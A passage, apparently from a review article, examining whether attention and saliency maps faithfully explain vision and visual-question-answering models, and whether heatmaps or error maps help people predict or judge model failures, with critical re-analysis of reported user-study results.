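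In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had computed the substitute weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so there might be no trained network that would produce those weights. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

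They first gave every word the same weight and found that on some of the datasets the networks performed about as well as before. Those tasks didn't need attention, so they couldn't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the remaining datasets, they trained new networks to reproduce the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. This worked to some extent, but the weights could not diverge as freely as Jain and Wallace's had.

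Wiegreffe and Pinter then transferred weights into a simpler network that handled each word without its context. Weights from the original network helped it more than weights it learned itself, while the deliberately different weights helped much less. The original weights had evidently captured real information about which words mattered, but that does not make them a complete account of a prediction. The two sides disagreed partly about how much the word "explanation" should imply.

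Xi and colleagues ran a newer test similar to the shuffling test. They replaced the learned attention scores in selected layers of four vision-language models with random noise, then ran each model on seven benchmarks. Only four of the 28 benchmark scores were lower than the originals, and none fell by more than about half a point. If random attention scores work as well as learned ones in those layers, a heatmap of the learned scores there is a poor guide to what the answer depended on.

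Experiments that cover part of the image lead to a different conclusion. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11 for PaliGemma. Hiding that much of an image might lower accuracy whichever patches were hidden, so a controlled test by Cao and colleagues is more informative. For 115 questions about an object's attributes, they covered either the object or an area of equal size elsewhere, and measured the correct option's lead over its strongest rival in the model's raw scores. Covering the object reduced the lead by 13.3 more than covering the other area did. On the 15 questions the model had originally answered wrongly, the extra reduction was only 1.5, though still clearly above zero.

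The two kinds of result are compatible. Covering an object removes the information it provides, whereas disturbing the weights in some layers leaves other routes for that information to reach the answer. The region in a map can therefore matter even where the particular weights do not. The small effect for wrong answers also fits with the model having attended to the object but obtained little information from it.

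### Randomisation tests

A more basic doubt is whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. An overlay that traces the outline of a bird looks like an explanation of the label "bird", but a program that only finds edges in photographs could produce a similar overlay without any model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, from last to first. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but cannot learn what a bird looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

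Grad-CAM and the simplest gradient maps changed with the randomisation. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, produces crisp, detailed maps that hardly changed when the later layers were random. The same was true when it was combined with Grad-CAM. People had valued these maps for looking sensible, but the maps still looked sensible after the network could no longer classify anything.

Passing the tests shows that a map depends on what the model has learned, but the map could still give a false picture of which regions mattered. Failing is more decisive evidence against a map, at least for anyone who wants to use it to find a model's mistakes. The tests also give a reason to distrust the common practice of choosing a method or layer because its maps look right.

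### Changing the map but not the prediction

Several studies since 2019 have shown that small alterations to an image can change an image classifier's saliency map without changing its prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) extended this finding to CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image matches a written description. In one example, the altered photograph looked the same as the original to a person, and CLIP still labeled it "bench", but the heatmap moved from the bench to irrelevant surroundings.

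They tested three versions of CLIP on three collections of photographs. The probabilities the model assigned to its labels changed by at most 0.004. To compare the heatmaps, they took the brightest patches before and after the alteration and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either, so identical maps would score 1.

| Photographs | Overlap of the brightest patches, range over three versions of CLIP |
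|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 |

The overlap of 0.45 on ImageNet means that about 62% of the brightest patches stayed in place, and the overlap of 0.87 on Flickr30k means that about 93% did. The effect was considerable on ImageNet but slight on Flickr30k, so the striking examples are not typical of every dataset.

The heatmaps in this study showed how closely each image patch matched the description, so they were not attention maps or Grad-CAM maps. CLIP's prediction comes from a single summary of the whole image, which helps to explain how the heatmap could change while the prediction stayed the same. The result shows that a stable, correct prediction does not guarantee a trustworthy map. However, the images had been deliberately altered, so the result does not show how often maps mislead on ordinary photographs.

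### From the map to the user

A researcher scores a map's relevance by adding up the weights inside a box, while a user glances at a smoothed and stretched overlay and already has some idea of how hard the question is. Measurements of the model would be the same whether users trusted every relevant map or never looked at the maps, so only experiments with people can show how users respond.

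## Early experiments on foreseeing a system's mistakes from its attention maps

Between 2018 and 2020, three studies tested whether explanations help people cope with the mistakes of a visual question answering system. The 2018 study found that heatmaps made no significant difference. The 2019 study found that explanations helped people in a guessing game, though heatmaps alone did not clearly help. In the 2020 study, explanations made people better at predicting the system's failures but not its successes.

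### Learning a system's habits

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) used a system that picks one of 1,000 possible answers to any question. They collected 28,000 responses from 280 online workers in two tasks, failure prediction and knowledge prediction. Knowledge prediction was harder because workers had to guess the system's exact answer.

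The system's answers followed patterns that an observer could learn. For instance, when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole picture, even if the object was not there. To make such patterns easier to notice, the researchers gave each worker a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", with 100 different images. The first 50 were for practice, and after each one some workers learned whether the system had been right or, in knowledge prediction, what it had answered. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

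| | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction every time | 58.29 ("correct") | 13.40 ("no") |
| System's most common answer to each question | – | 31.43 |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66 | 21.27 |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75 | 51.11 |

Feedback on 50 examples raised workers' accuracy by 13.09 percentage points in failure prediction and 29.84 in knowledge prediction. In knowledge prediction, workers evidently learned more than the system's most common answers, because guessing those alone would have scored only 31.43%. Failure prediction has no such baseline. A worker who noticed that the system usually got "What time is it?" wrong could do well by predicting failure every time, so some of the 13.09 points may come from learning how the system generally does on a question rather than how it does on individual images.

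### What the heatmaps added

Other workers also saw one of three explanations: attention maps over the image and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM map for the system's preferred answer, or bars showing its confidence in its top five answers without naming them. The researchers showed these explanations throughout, only during practice, or, for workers who had received no feedback, only during the test. None of this made a statistically significant difference in either task. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reported that workers did slightly worse at knowledge prediction when they had explanations.

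When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "overfit" to the explanations and "hallucinate patterns". Overfitting means adopting a rule that suits the examples at hand but fails on new ones, which can easily happen with 50 examples. Suppose a system is right half the time and someone considers ten unrelated, worthless rules, such as "it's right when the map has two bright spots". Each rule has a 10% chance of matching at least 30 of the 50 results by luck, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will. One worker commented, more accurately, that the system could look at the right spot and still guess wrong.

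The researchers also trained simple neural networks to predict failures, which gives some idea of how much people could have learned from the explanations. A network that received only the five confidence values was right 61% of the time, little better than always predicting success, so the bars contained almost nothing for workers to use. A network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one that received the question and the image, so the maps contained some information about failure. But the networks learned from about 81,000 examples and may have used patterns that no person would notice.

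The 65% means that failures were partly predictable without seeing how the system worked. This is still true of much stronger models. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that leading vision-language models share a small set of recurring failures, and that a simpler model can learn to predict them from the image and question alone. An experienced user might do the same, in which case a heatmap would add less.

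Three features of the 2018 experiment limit what it can show about heatmaps. First, the groups were small. In the 2017 version, two workers answered each of the seven questions, for a total of 14 people and 700 test predictions per condition. Even if all the predictions were independent, a difference of less than about 4.5 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. Second, questions such as "Is it raining?" and "What room is this?" concern the whole scene, so there is no single region that a sensible map should highlight. Third, the results are overall accuracies, which could hide a change in how often people expected the system to succeed.

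An experiment in the 2017 version, without explanations or feedback, shows how strong that tendency can be. Eighty-eight people made predictions about 1,000 image-question pairs. They expected the system to be right 75.46% of the time, but it was right only 61.52% of the time. Their predictions were correct 59.88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success. These figures imply that they predicted success for about 79% of the questions the system answered correctly and 70% of those it got wrong. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore only about 0.27, and they were strongly biased towards expecting success (c of about −0.66). When people are this optimistic, a heatmap that makes them more doubtful could be useful even if it does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

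### A guessing game

People often have to act on a system's answers without being able to check them. *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by the lead researcher of the dump-truck study, recreated this situation with a version of Twenty Questions. The computer secretly picked one image from a set of similar ones. The player saw the whole set, asked questions about the secret image, and used a VQA system's answers to identify it. Some of the answers were wrong, so the player had to decide which to believe. Players started with ten points, lost one for each question and scored nothing if they chose the wrong image.

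In the main experiment, 69 online workers played 1,469 games with five images each. Most of them alternated between five games without explanations and five with them. One group saw attention maps, another saw five related questions with the system's answers, and a third saw both. A control group never saw explanations. The explanations covered all five images, so they did not directly reveal the secret one.

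| Explanation | Games won with explanations | Games won by the same group without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.7% | 64.9% | 1.8 |
| Related questions and answers | 71.5% | 64.5% | 6.9 |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% | 5.8 |

The researchers reported larger gains because they compared these win rates with the average for all workers' first sessions, 61.15%. By that measure, related questions raised the win rate by 10.3 points (p = 0.0019), and attention maps raised it by 5.5 points, though the second gain was not significant (p = 0.1). Workers saw explanations only in later sessions, so practice could have inflated the gains, although the control group did not clearly improve as it played.

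In one game, the system had answered "toilet", and the fourth image contained the most obvious toilet. The answers to related questions revealed that the system had also detected a toilet in the fifth image, probably because it had mistaken a bathtub or sink for one. The player therefore asked whether there was a sink, then correctly chose the fifth image. Related questions show how the system interprets each picture, and a player can use that information as an extra clue, but this is not quite the same as learning when to distrust an answer.

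The problem is more serious in an earlier version of the game, in which about 60 people in six teams chose from 20 images and could spend two extra points on explanations. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others. However, the related answers and a list of detected objects described only the secret image, so anyone who chose explanations also got more facts about it. Players also used explanations more often in the second half of their games (91%) than in the first (61%), so they tended to have had more practice when they used them.

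Ray and colleagues then examined the quality of the explanations in the main experiment. Players won more often in games where they had rated the explanations very helpful before knowing the result. Separate raters judged whether each explanation was correct for the secret image. Incorrect explanations lowered the win rate, perhaps because they made players doubt correct answers, while correct attention maps did not raise it. When most of the system's answers were wrong, players who saw at least one reasonably correct explanation won significantly more often than players without explanations (p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that explanations exposed doubtful answers and led players to ask follow-up questions. Games with a good explanation may also have been easier in some other way, since nobody assigned good and bad explanations at random.

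### When a helpful explanation goes with a wrong prediction

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) returned to failure prediction, but with a wide variety of questions, excluding only yes-or-no and counting questions. Ninety people in six groups completed 10,513 trials, each doing as many as they could in an hour.

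| Group (15 people each) | Explanation | Trials | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 4,124 | 275 |
| Spatial attention | Attention map | 1,826 | 122 |
| Active attention | Attention map that the user can redraw | 1,021 | 68 |
| Semantic | Labelled boxes, links between objects, short written descriptions | 1,261 | 84 |
| Object attention | Highlighted objects | 1,435 | 96 |
| All explanations | All of the above | 846 | 56 |

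The groups that received explanations alternated between five trials with them and five without. In trials with explanations, participants rated how helpful each explanation was and then predicted whether the system would be right. After every trial, they saw the correct answer, the system's top five answers and its confidence.

Explanations improved participants' overall accuracy, but when Alipour and colleagues separated the trials by whether the system was right, the effect was significant only for wrong answers (p < 0.0001, against 0.061 for right ones). Participants may have become better at recognising likely failures, or they may have become more doubtful about everything. General doubt would lower accuracy when the system was right, but the non-significant result for those trials cannot show whether it did. Seeing every kind of explanation was no better than seeing one. In interviews,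 participants who saw every kind described being overwhelmed, or confused when explanations conflicted.

Higher helpfulness ratings went with more accurate predictions when the system was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. This would happen if people tended to expect a correct answer when they liked the explanation. If so, the gain on wrong answers may have come largely from explanations that people found unhelpful. For example, a map that highlights an irrelevant part of the picture does little to explain an answer but gives people a good reason to expect a wrong one.

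The ratings do not show that the explanations caused the mistaken predictions, since a clear photograph and an easy-looking question could lead someone both to approve of the map and to expect the system to succeed. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, which concerned questions about text, found a comparable pattern. Its 136 participants found saliency maps made by people more helpful than those made by machines, but higher trust in the AI and its explanations was associated with worse performance.

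Participants in the active attention group could experiment with the system. They first used its attention map to predict whether its answer would be right, then found out whether it was. Next, they drew a new map over the image, trying to correct the answer if it was wrong or change it if it was right. The system multiplied its image features by the drawn map, which strengthened the highlighted areas and weakened the rest, and produced a second answer. Participants also predicted whether this answer would be right.

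These participants were more confident in their first predictions than the other groups given explanations, but less accurate on average. Being able to redraw the map may have made them feel that they understood the system better than they did. Their predictions about the second answer improved substantially over the session, but they made each one after seeing how the system answered the same question with its own map. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of redrawing might teach people more than a single round.

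### Why the results differ

Related experiments also disagree. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites the 2018 result alongside a similar one for text classification, in which none of five kinds of explanation clearly helped people predict a model's output on new examples. But *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that saliency maps significantly improved people's accuracy in predicting an image classifier's output, though only to 60.7%.

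Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers scored the predictions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported overall accuracy, while Alipour and colleagues also separated right answers from wrong ones. Suppose, for example, that a system is right 58% of the time and that heatmaps make people more doubtful, with these invented results:

| | Accuracy when the system is right | Accuracy when the system is wrong | Overall accuracy |
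|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 80% | 40% | 63% |
| With maps | 74% | 50% | 64% |

The 2018 study would have found no effect, the 2020 study would have found a considerable improvement on wrong answers, and both would be correct. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) addresses a related problem by balancing test items between those a model got right and those it got wrong, so people cannot do well just by assuming the model is right.

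The variety of questions may explain the two studies' different results better than feedback does. Workers in the 2018 study who saw "What room is this?" 100 times could learn the system's habits from the images and feedback alone. That is much harder when each question is new, so an explanation can help more. Participants in the 2020 study saw the system's answer after every trial, which gave them repeated chances to learn how useful its maps were. But many workers in the 2018 study also saw maps with feedback during practice, and the maps still did not help.

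The kinds of explanation also differed. The semantic group in the 2020 study saw boxes, labels and descriptions that people had written for the images, and the system's attention only determined which of them appeared. Any benefit could have come partly from this human knowledge. The highlighted objects also came from a different image network from the one the system used to answer, so they were not a direct record of its reasoning. In the 2019 game, too, the clearest gain came from words rather than heatmaps. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018) found that people judged whether a VQA model was right with 57.5% accuracy when given no explanation and 70% when given both written reasons and highlighted evidence. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the highlighting.

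The groups in the 2020 study also differed in how long they spent on each trial. If everyone used the full hour, people in the control group spent about 13 seconds per trial, while people who saw all the explanations spent more than a minute. Looking longer at an image and a question might improve predictions regardless of what the explanation contains. Practice would have favored the control group, because each person in it saw the answers to about 275 questions, compared with only 56 in the group with all the explanations. These effects may not cancel out, and the experiment cannot separate them from the effect of the explanations. A control group that spent the same time on each item, perhaps by describing the image before making a prediction, would have helped.

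The 2020 study's very small p-values also call for caution. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that experiments in which people predict a model's behaviour are hard to scale, and researchers may be tempted to make up for having few participants by running many trials. Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which in its usual form treats every trial as independent. But their 10,513 trials came from only 90 people, and a person who is optimistic in one trial will probably be optimistic in the next. If just 5% of the variation in accuracy came from lasting differences between people, the trials would provide about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The effect on wrong answers might survive a correction for this, but the published p-value overstates the evidence for it.

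## The experiment that found users misled, and the error maps meant to help them

The dump truck example comes from an experiment by Ray and colleagues in which participants predicted whether the model would fail, so they never saw its answers. Unlike in the earlier studies, the researchers also measured how relevant each map was, to check whether sensible-looking maps in particular misled people. They then designed a second kind of heatmap, the error map, to warn people when the model was likely to go wrong over a region it had attended to.

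### Comparing a map with where people look

Measuring relevance requires a record of where people look. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) had collected one in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They gave online workers blurred photographs, and the workers rubbed each one with the mouse to sharpen the parts that someone would need to answer a question. About 800 workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 image-question pairs.

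Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and checked each one by having other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. In the best version, the workers knew the right answer from the start. With their images, the second group answered 78.7% of questions correctly, compared with 80.0% when the whole photograph was in focus. The maps therefore mark regions that are nearly sufficient for answering correctly, but someone still working out the answer might look elsewhere than the workers who already knew it.

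Relevance is the rank correlation between a heatmap and one of these human maps. Both maps go onto the same grid, and the regions of each are ranked from most to least attended. If no two regions tie,

relevance = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of regions. Suppose people rank four regions as truck, road, trees, sky, and the model ranks them as truck, trees, road, sky. Two regions differ by one rank each, so the sum is 2 and the relevance is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

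Because relevance depends only on the order of the weights, a nearly even spread can score as well as a sharp peak. The order of the dim background regions also counts as much as that of the bright ones, although a user can hardly see it. Two maps with the same relevance may therefore look quite different.

The maps of two people who answered the same question had an average correlation of 0.62. Attention maps from the VQA models of 2016 had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the human maps. A blob in the middle of the picture reached 0.46, because people tend to ask about whatever is in the middle. The ordinary attention maps in Ray and colleagues' experiment averaged just over 0.3, whether the answer was right or wrong. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may have used different questions and grids, but it suggests that a typical map in the experiment matched human attention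 less well than a blob that stays in the middle whatever the picture or question. The truck map was probably better than most.

### Were users misled?

Participants were more likely to expect a correct answer when the map was more relevant, but relevance was about the same for right and wrong answers, so it could not help them tell the two apart. Recent models have the same problem. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a classifier that was trained on 11 features of a model's attention but predicted correctness only 52% to 55% of the time.

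People who saw ordinary maps expected the system to succeed on 50.4% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 50.7% for people who saw no map. This suggests that ordinary maps did not mislead people overall, although Ray and colleagues conclude that relevant maps often mislead users about wrong answers.

Two explanations fit these results. Relevant maps may have raised people's expectations while irrelevant ones lowered them by a similar amount, so that the errors cancelled out in the average. The false assumption about maps would produce this pattern, and it would mean that some people were misled about some answers. Alternatively, the maps may have had little influence. A clear photograph of one large object tends to produce a relevant map, but it also looks like an easy case, so people might have expected success without seeing any map. Testing these explanations would require comparing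 predictions for the same images with and without maps, separately for high and low relevance. HIVE, which used a different task, found little connection between how well heatmaps located an object and how well people judged.

### How an error map works

To build error maps, Ray and colleagues started with a record of the VQA model's successes and failures on questions with known answers. They used it to train a second network, the Justifying Module, to predict whether the model would fail on a given case. For a new case, the module computes a failure score. Grad-CAM then works back from that score, just as it would from the score for an answer such as "pickup", and highlights the image regions that raised the failure score.

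An ordinary Grad-CAM map for "pickup" would highlight the truck, which could make the mistake look reasonable. An error map might highlight the same truck, but as a reason to doubt the prediction.

An error map directly shows only why the second network expects a failure, which may have little to do with what goes wrong inside the first. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021), which highlights the pixels behind an image classifier's mistakes, tested its highlights more directly by covering those pixels. In some cases, the classifier then gave the right label. Ray and colleagues report no such test for error maps, so the regions they highlight are associated with failure, but nobody has shown that these regions cause it.

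An online gallery from the same project, *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, shows 100 randomly chosen test cases with advice on reading the maps. A user should expect a right answer if the error map is empty or lies away from the attended region, and a wrong one if it falls strongly on that region. A wrong answer is also likely if the attention map highlights something irrelevant. For "Who uses this bathroom?", the error map was strong over the relevant region, and the model answered "people" where the dataset had "patient". For a question about which way a giraffe was facing, the error map also touched the relevant region but was fainter than the attention map, and the answer was right. Users therefore have to compare the brightness of the two heatmaps as well as their positions.

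The gallery lists the module's forecast for every case. Suppose an answer counts as right only when it matches the dataset's answer, with "black and white" accepted for "black white". The VQA model then got 55 of the 100 questions right. The module forecast 73 of the 100 outcomes correctly, which is close to the 70% accuracy that Ray and colleagues report for it. Sorting the cases by type of question shows where it succeeded:

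| Type of question | Cases | Wrong answers | Wrong answers the module foresaw | Right answers it expected to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 42 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Other | 44 | 26 | 20 | 1 |

The module predicted failure on every colour question and on only one yes-or-no question, which the model had answered correctly. Much of its prediction evidently came from the type of question rather than the image. In such cases, it is unclear what a highlighted region could add, and a note that the model is unreliable about colours might have worked as well. Simply trusting all yes-or-no answers and doubting all the others would have been right in 63 of the 100 cases.

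### Scoring maps without asking users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Ray and colleagues also devised a helpfulness score meant to simulate how users interpret a map. According to *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, a page in XAITK, a collection of explainable AI software, when the model is right, a map scores well if it resembles human attention. When the model is wrong, it scores well if it points to the error-prone regions, which come from Grad-CAM and the network that predicts failure.

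The score makes sense as a replacement for plain relevance, because a map can be rated relevant for looking sensible even when the answer is wrong. Ray and colleagues tested this with attention maps from the Justifying Module, which they had trained to resemble human attention. These maps were the most relevant but not the most helpful. According to the gallery, they are nearly always relevant and centred, even when the VQA model is wrong, so their relevance doesn't indicate whether the model is right. It is less certain which map was the most helpful, because the scores of the two improved attention maps are swapped between two tables in the paper.

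Ray and colleagues report a correlation of more than 0.97 between helpfulness scores and users' accuracy. This is weaker evidence if it covers only a few kinds of map. Their table of users' accuracy has only three displays with maps, and two of these led to almost the same accuracy. Across these three, any score that rated those two about equally, and the ordinary map lower, would correlate with users' accuracy at close to 1.

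Developers could also game the score with a system that uses a failure predictor to choose which map to draw. If success seemed likely, the system would copy the regions a person would look at, and if failure seemed likely, it would highlight the error-prone regions. The score would rise, and users who knew how to read the maps might well predict failures better. But the maps would not record the model's attention, just as Jacovi and Goldberg's random punctuation marks did not record a model's reasoning. As XAITK describes the score, the part for wrong answers has another weakness. Its standard comes from the same method that produces the error maps, so an error map would do well on that part by construction.

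Later work on simulated users recognises similar limits. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations* trains a program to perform a user's task with the help of explanations. The paper warns that researchers could choose explanations that teach the program a great deal but mislead people, so it advises checking separately that an explanation is faithful and stable. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives its simulated user a limited memory, since a real person can focus on only a few examples at once, and uses it only to find promising explanations to test with people. XAITK likewise calls users' accuracy the gold standard, which the helpfulness score cannot replace.

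### What users gained

In the user study, one group saw no map and another saw the model's ordinary attention map. Two more groups saw an error map and an improved attention map, either the best-performing one from the VQA model or the one trained to look human. The table gives the percentages of correct predictions and the values of d′ (sensitivity) and c (acceptance tendency) calculated from them.

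| What participants saw | Overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18 | 64.02 | 49.31 | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87 | 63.16 | 49.56 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Best attention map and error map | 60.00 | 59.53 | 60.42 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Human-trained attention map and error map | 60.13 | 65.21 | 55.06 | 0.52 | −0.13 |

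Participants who saw the ordinary map were no better at telling likely successes from likely failures, and no more inclined to expect success. Chandrasekaran and colleagues likewise found in 2018 that heatmaps made no significant difference to how well people predicted failures.

Both displays with error maps raised sensitivity (d′) from about 0.3 to 0.5. Even if this improvement holds up, it is modest, because someone with a d′ of 0.5 and no bias toward either answer would still be wrong about 40% of the time.

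Showing the best attention map with the error map raised participants' accuracy on wrong answers the most, to 11 percentage points above their accuracy with no map. Their accuracy on right answers fell by more than four points, because they had become more doubtful in general. If they had become this much more doubtful but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, their accuracy on wrong answers would have risen from 49% to about 57%. Greater doubt therefore accounts for roughly eight of the 11 points, and a better ability to tell right from wrong answers accounts for the other three.

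Participants who saw the human-trained map with the error map gained less on wrong answers, about six points, but they also did slightly better on right ones. Theirs is the more useful result for a system that is usually right. If the model answered 80% of questions correctly and people behaved as they did in the experiment, accuracy would be 61% with no map, 60% with the best attention map and error map, and 63% with the human-trained map and error map. Once a model is right more than about 71% of the time, the doubt that came with the best attention map costs more correct predictions than it saves. (Always predicting success would beat all of these groups, though it would miss every failure.)

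The paper's abstract puts the improvement over the baselines at "an expected 30%", but the paper does not derive this figure from the table, and none of the calculations below produces it. The gain is about three percentage points, which XAITK describes as a rise from 57% to 60%. This is about 5% of the original accuracy. If one counts only accuracy above the 50% that people would get by guessing, the improvement is between 39% and 47%, depending on which groups one compares.

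A gain of three points could also be due to chance unless each group made about 2,100 independent predictions, or more if each person made many of them. The groups also judged different mixtures of cases. The percentages imply that the model was right in about 54% of cases for the two groups without error maps, 47% for the group with the best attention map, and 50% for the group with the human-trained one. Weighting the model's right and wrong answers equally removes this difference and still leaves a gain of between three and four points, but it can't correct the comparison if one group's images had outcomes that were easier to predict.

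It is also unclear which part of the display helped. Each group that saw an error map also saw an attention map that differed from the ordinary one, and no group saw the error map alone or an improved attention map alone. The error map may account for all of the improvement, or the new attention maps may account for some of it.

The experiment also lacked a group that received the failure predictor's verdict as a plain warning. The predictor was right 70% of the time, so participants who followed it would have done about ten percentage points better than those who studied the heatmaps. In the gallery cases, the predictor's d′ is about 1.2, more than twice that of either group with error maps. Turning the verdict into a heatmap may have lost most of the useful information.

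But people might not have followed a plain warning. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that telling people how uncertain an AI was did not stop them from switching to its wrong suggestions. One format did help them match their reliance to the AI's real success rate. It expressed the uncertainty as a frequency adjusted to match that rate.

### After the error map

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment or tested the same error maps on a new group of users. Members of the team soon tried another approach with a VQA model of the same design. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) showed people how the model answered the same question about different versions of a picture, some with an object removed. Participants then predicted whether the model would answer that question correctly for a new picture.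 The last column averages participants' accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong.

| Examples shown before the prediction | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | 70.42 | 45.60 | 58.01 |
| Two random images with other questions | 78.26 | 46.30 | 62.28 |
| Objects removed according to the model's attention | 77.16 | 42.81 | 59.98 |
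| Objects removed according to human attention | 73.14 | 54.48 | 63.81 |
| Different real photographs | 85.88 | 43.84 | 64.86 |

The model's attention was a poor guide to which objects to remove. Examples chosen this way raised the average by only two points, less than random examples did, while examples based on human attention raised it by almost six. Only the human-attention examples helped much with wrong answers. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with error maps, but two well-chosen examples of the model's behaviour helped at least as much here as the extra heatmap did in the earlier study.

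*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to the error map. It adds a network to a medical model that rebuilds each input from the features the model extracted. Where the rebuilt image differs from the original, the model has probably failed to capture something. The method weights these differences by how much each region matters to the prediction and shows the result as a heatmap of uncertainty. Unlike an error map, it does not require training on past mistakes.

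Five medical experts tried the maps, each judging nine predictions about blood cells. They first saw each prediction with a numerical uncertainty score, and still agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions. They then saw the heatmap and said whether it had changed their confidence. Their confidence generally rose for correct predictions and fell for wrong ones with high uncertainty scores.

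The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores. In four of these 15 responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong prediction. Each time, the expert said this was because the map matched their own sources of uncertainty. The map was meant to prompt doubt, but it reassured them because it looked sensible, much as an ordinary attention map might. The study had five experts and no group that took a second look without the map, so it cannot show how common this is or how much of the change in confidence the maps caused.

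Failures can now be predicted better in models whose internal values are available. Mann and colleagues recommend basing the signal shown to users on classifiers that read a model's hidden state, rather than on the sharpness of attention maps. They also warn that developers could present answers that pass this check as established truth, even though some would still be wrong.

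## Judging an answer already given: heatmaps in image classification and document reading

Some experiments show people a system's answer with its heatmap and ask them to decide whether to believe it. These measure over-reliance more directly than experiments that ask people to predict whether the system will fail. But participants can also judge the answer from what they already know about trucks, birds and dogs, so researchers need a way to separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of that knowledge.

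### Birds without names

*HIVE* removed that knowledge by hiding the label names. Its 19 online studies, with 50 people each, covered Grad-CAM and three image classifiers designed to be easy to interpret. BagNet scores small patches of a picture for each label and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence that produced the decision. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of a picture with patches from training photographs. In one set of studies, each participant saw five right and five wrong predictions with their explanations and rated their confidence in each prediction. The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and acceptance tendency (c), calculated from the group averages.

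| Explanation | Photographs | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | −0.39 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |

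With Grad-CAM heatmaps, people could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones on the bird photographs, and did only a little better on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of animals and everyday objects. Someone with a d′ of 0.15 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting predictions would judge about 53% of them correctly, and someone with a d′ of 0.42 about 58%. A faithful heatmap does not necessarily help people judge predictions. BagNet's heatmaps exactly record the evidence it added up, yet on ImageNet people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones.

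The high acceptance rates are harder to interpret, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. The researchers left out such a group because, with the names hidden, its members would have had nothing to base their judgments on. The group would probably have had a d′ of zero, but we don't know how many predictions it would have accepted. If people accept 70% of a computer's predictions when they know nothing about them, then the Grad-CAM maps did not raise acceptance for the bird photographs, where the overall rate was also 70%.

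Other experiments make this plausible. Without heatmaps, participants in the belief-projection study and the 2017 study of visual question answering were too optimistic, expecting a right answer about three quarters of the time. The tasks were different, so these figures cannot replace a control group, but they show that people can be this optimistic without seeing a heatmap.

The researchers also checked whether people were more confident when a Grad-CAM map located the object well. They used three measures of this, including whether the map's brightest point fell inside a box drawn around the object. The correlation with confidence was close to zero. This is weak evidence against the idea that people take a relevant map as a sign that the answer is right. A box around a whole bird is a crude standard when the species depends on the colour of a wing bar, and people who do not know the predicted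 label cannot tell which part of the picture should matter.

### Choosing among four maps

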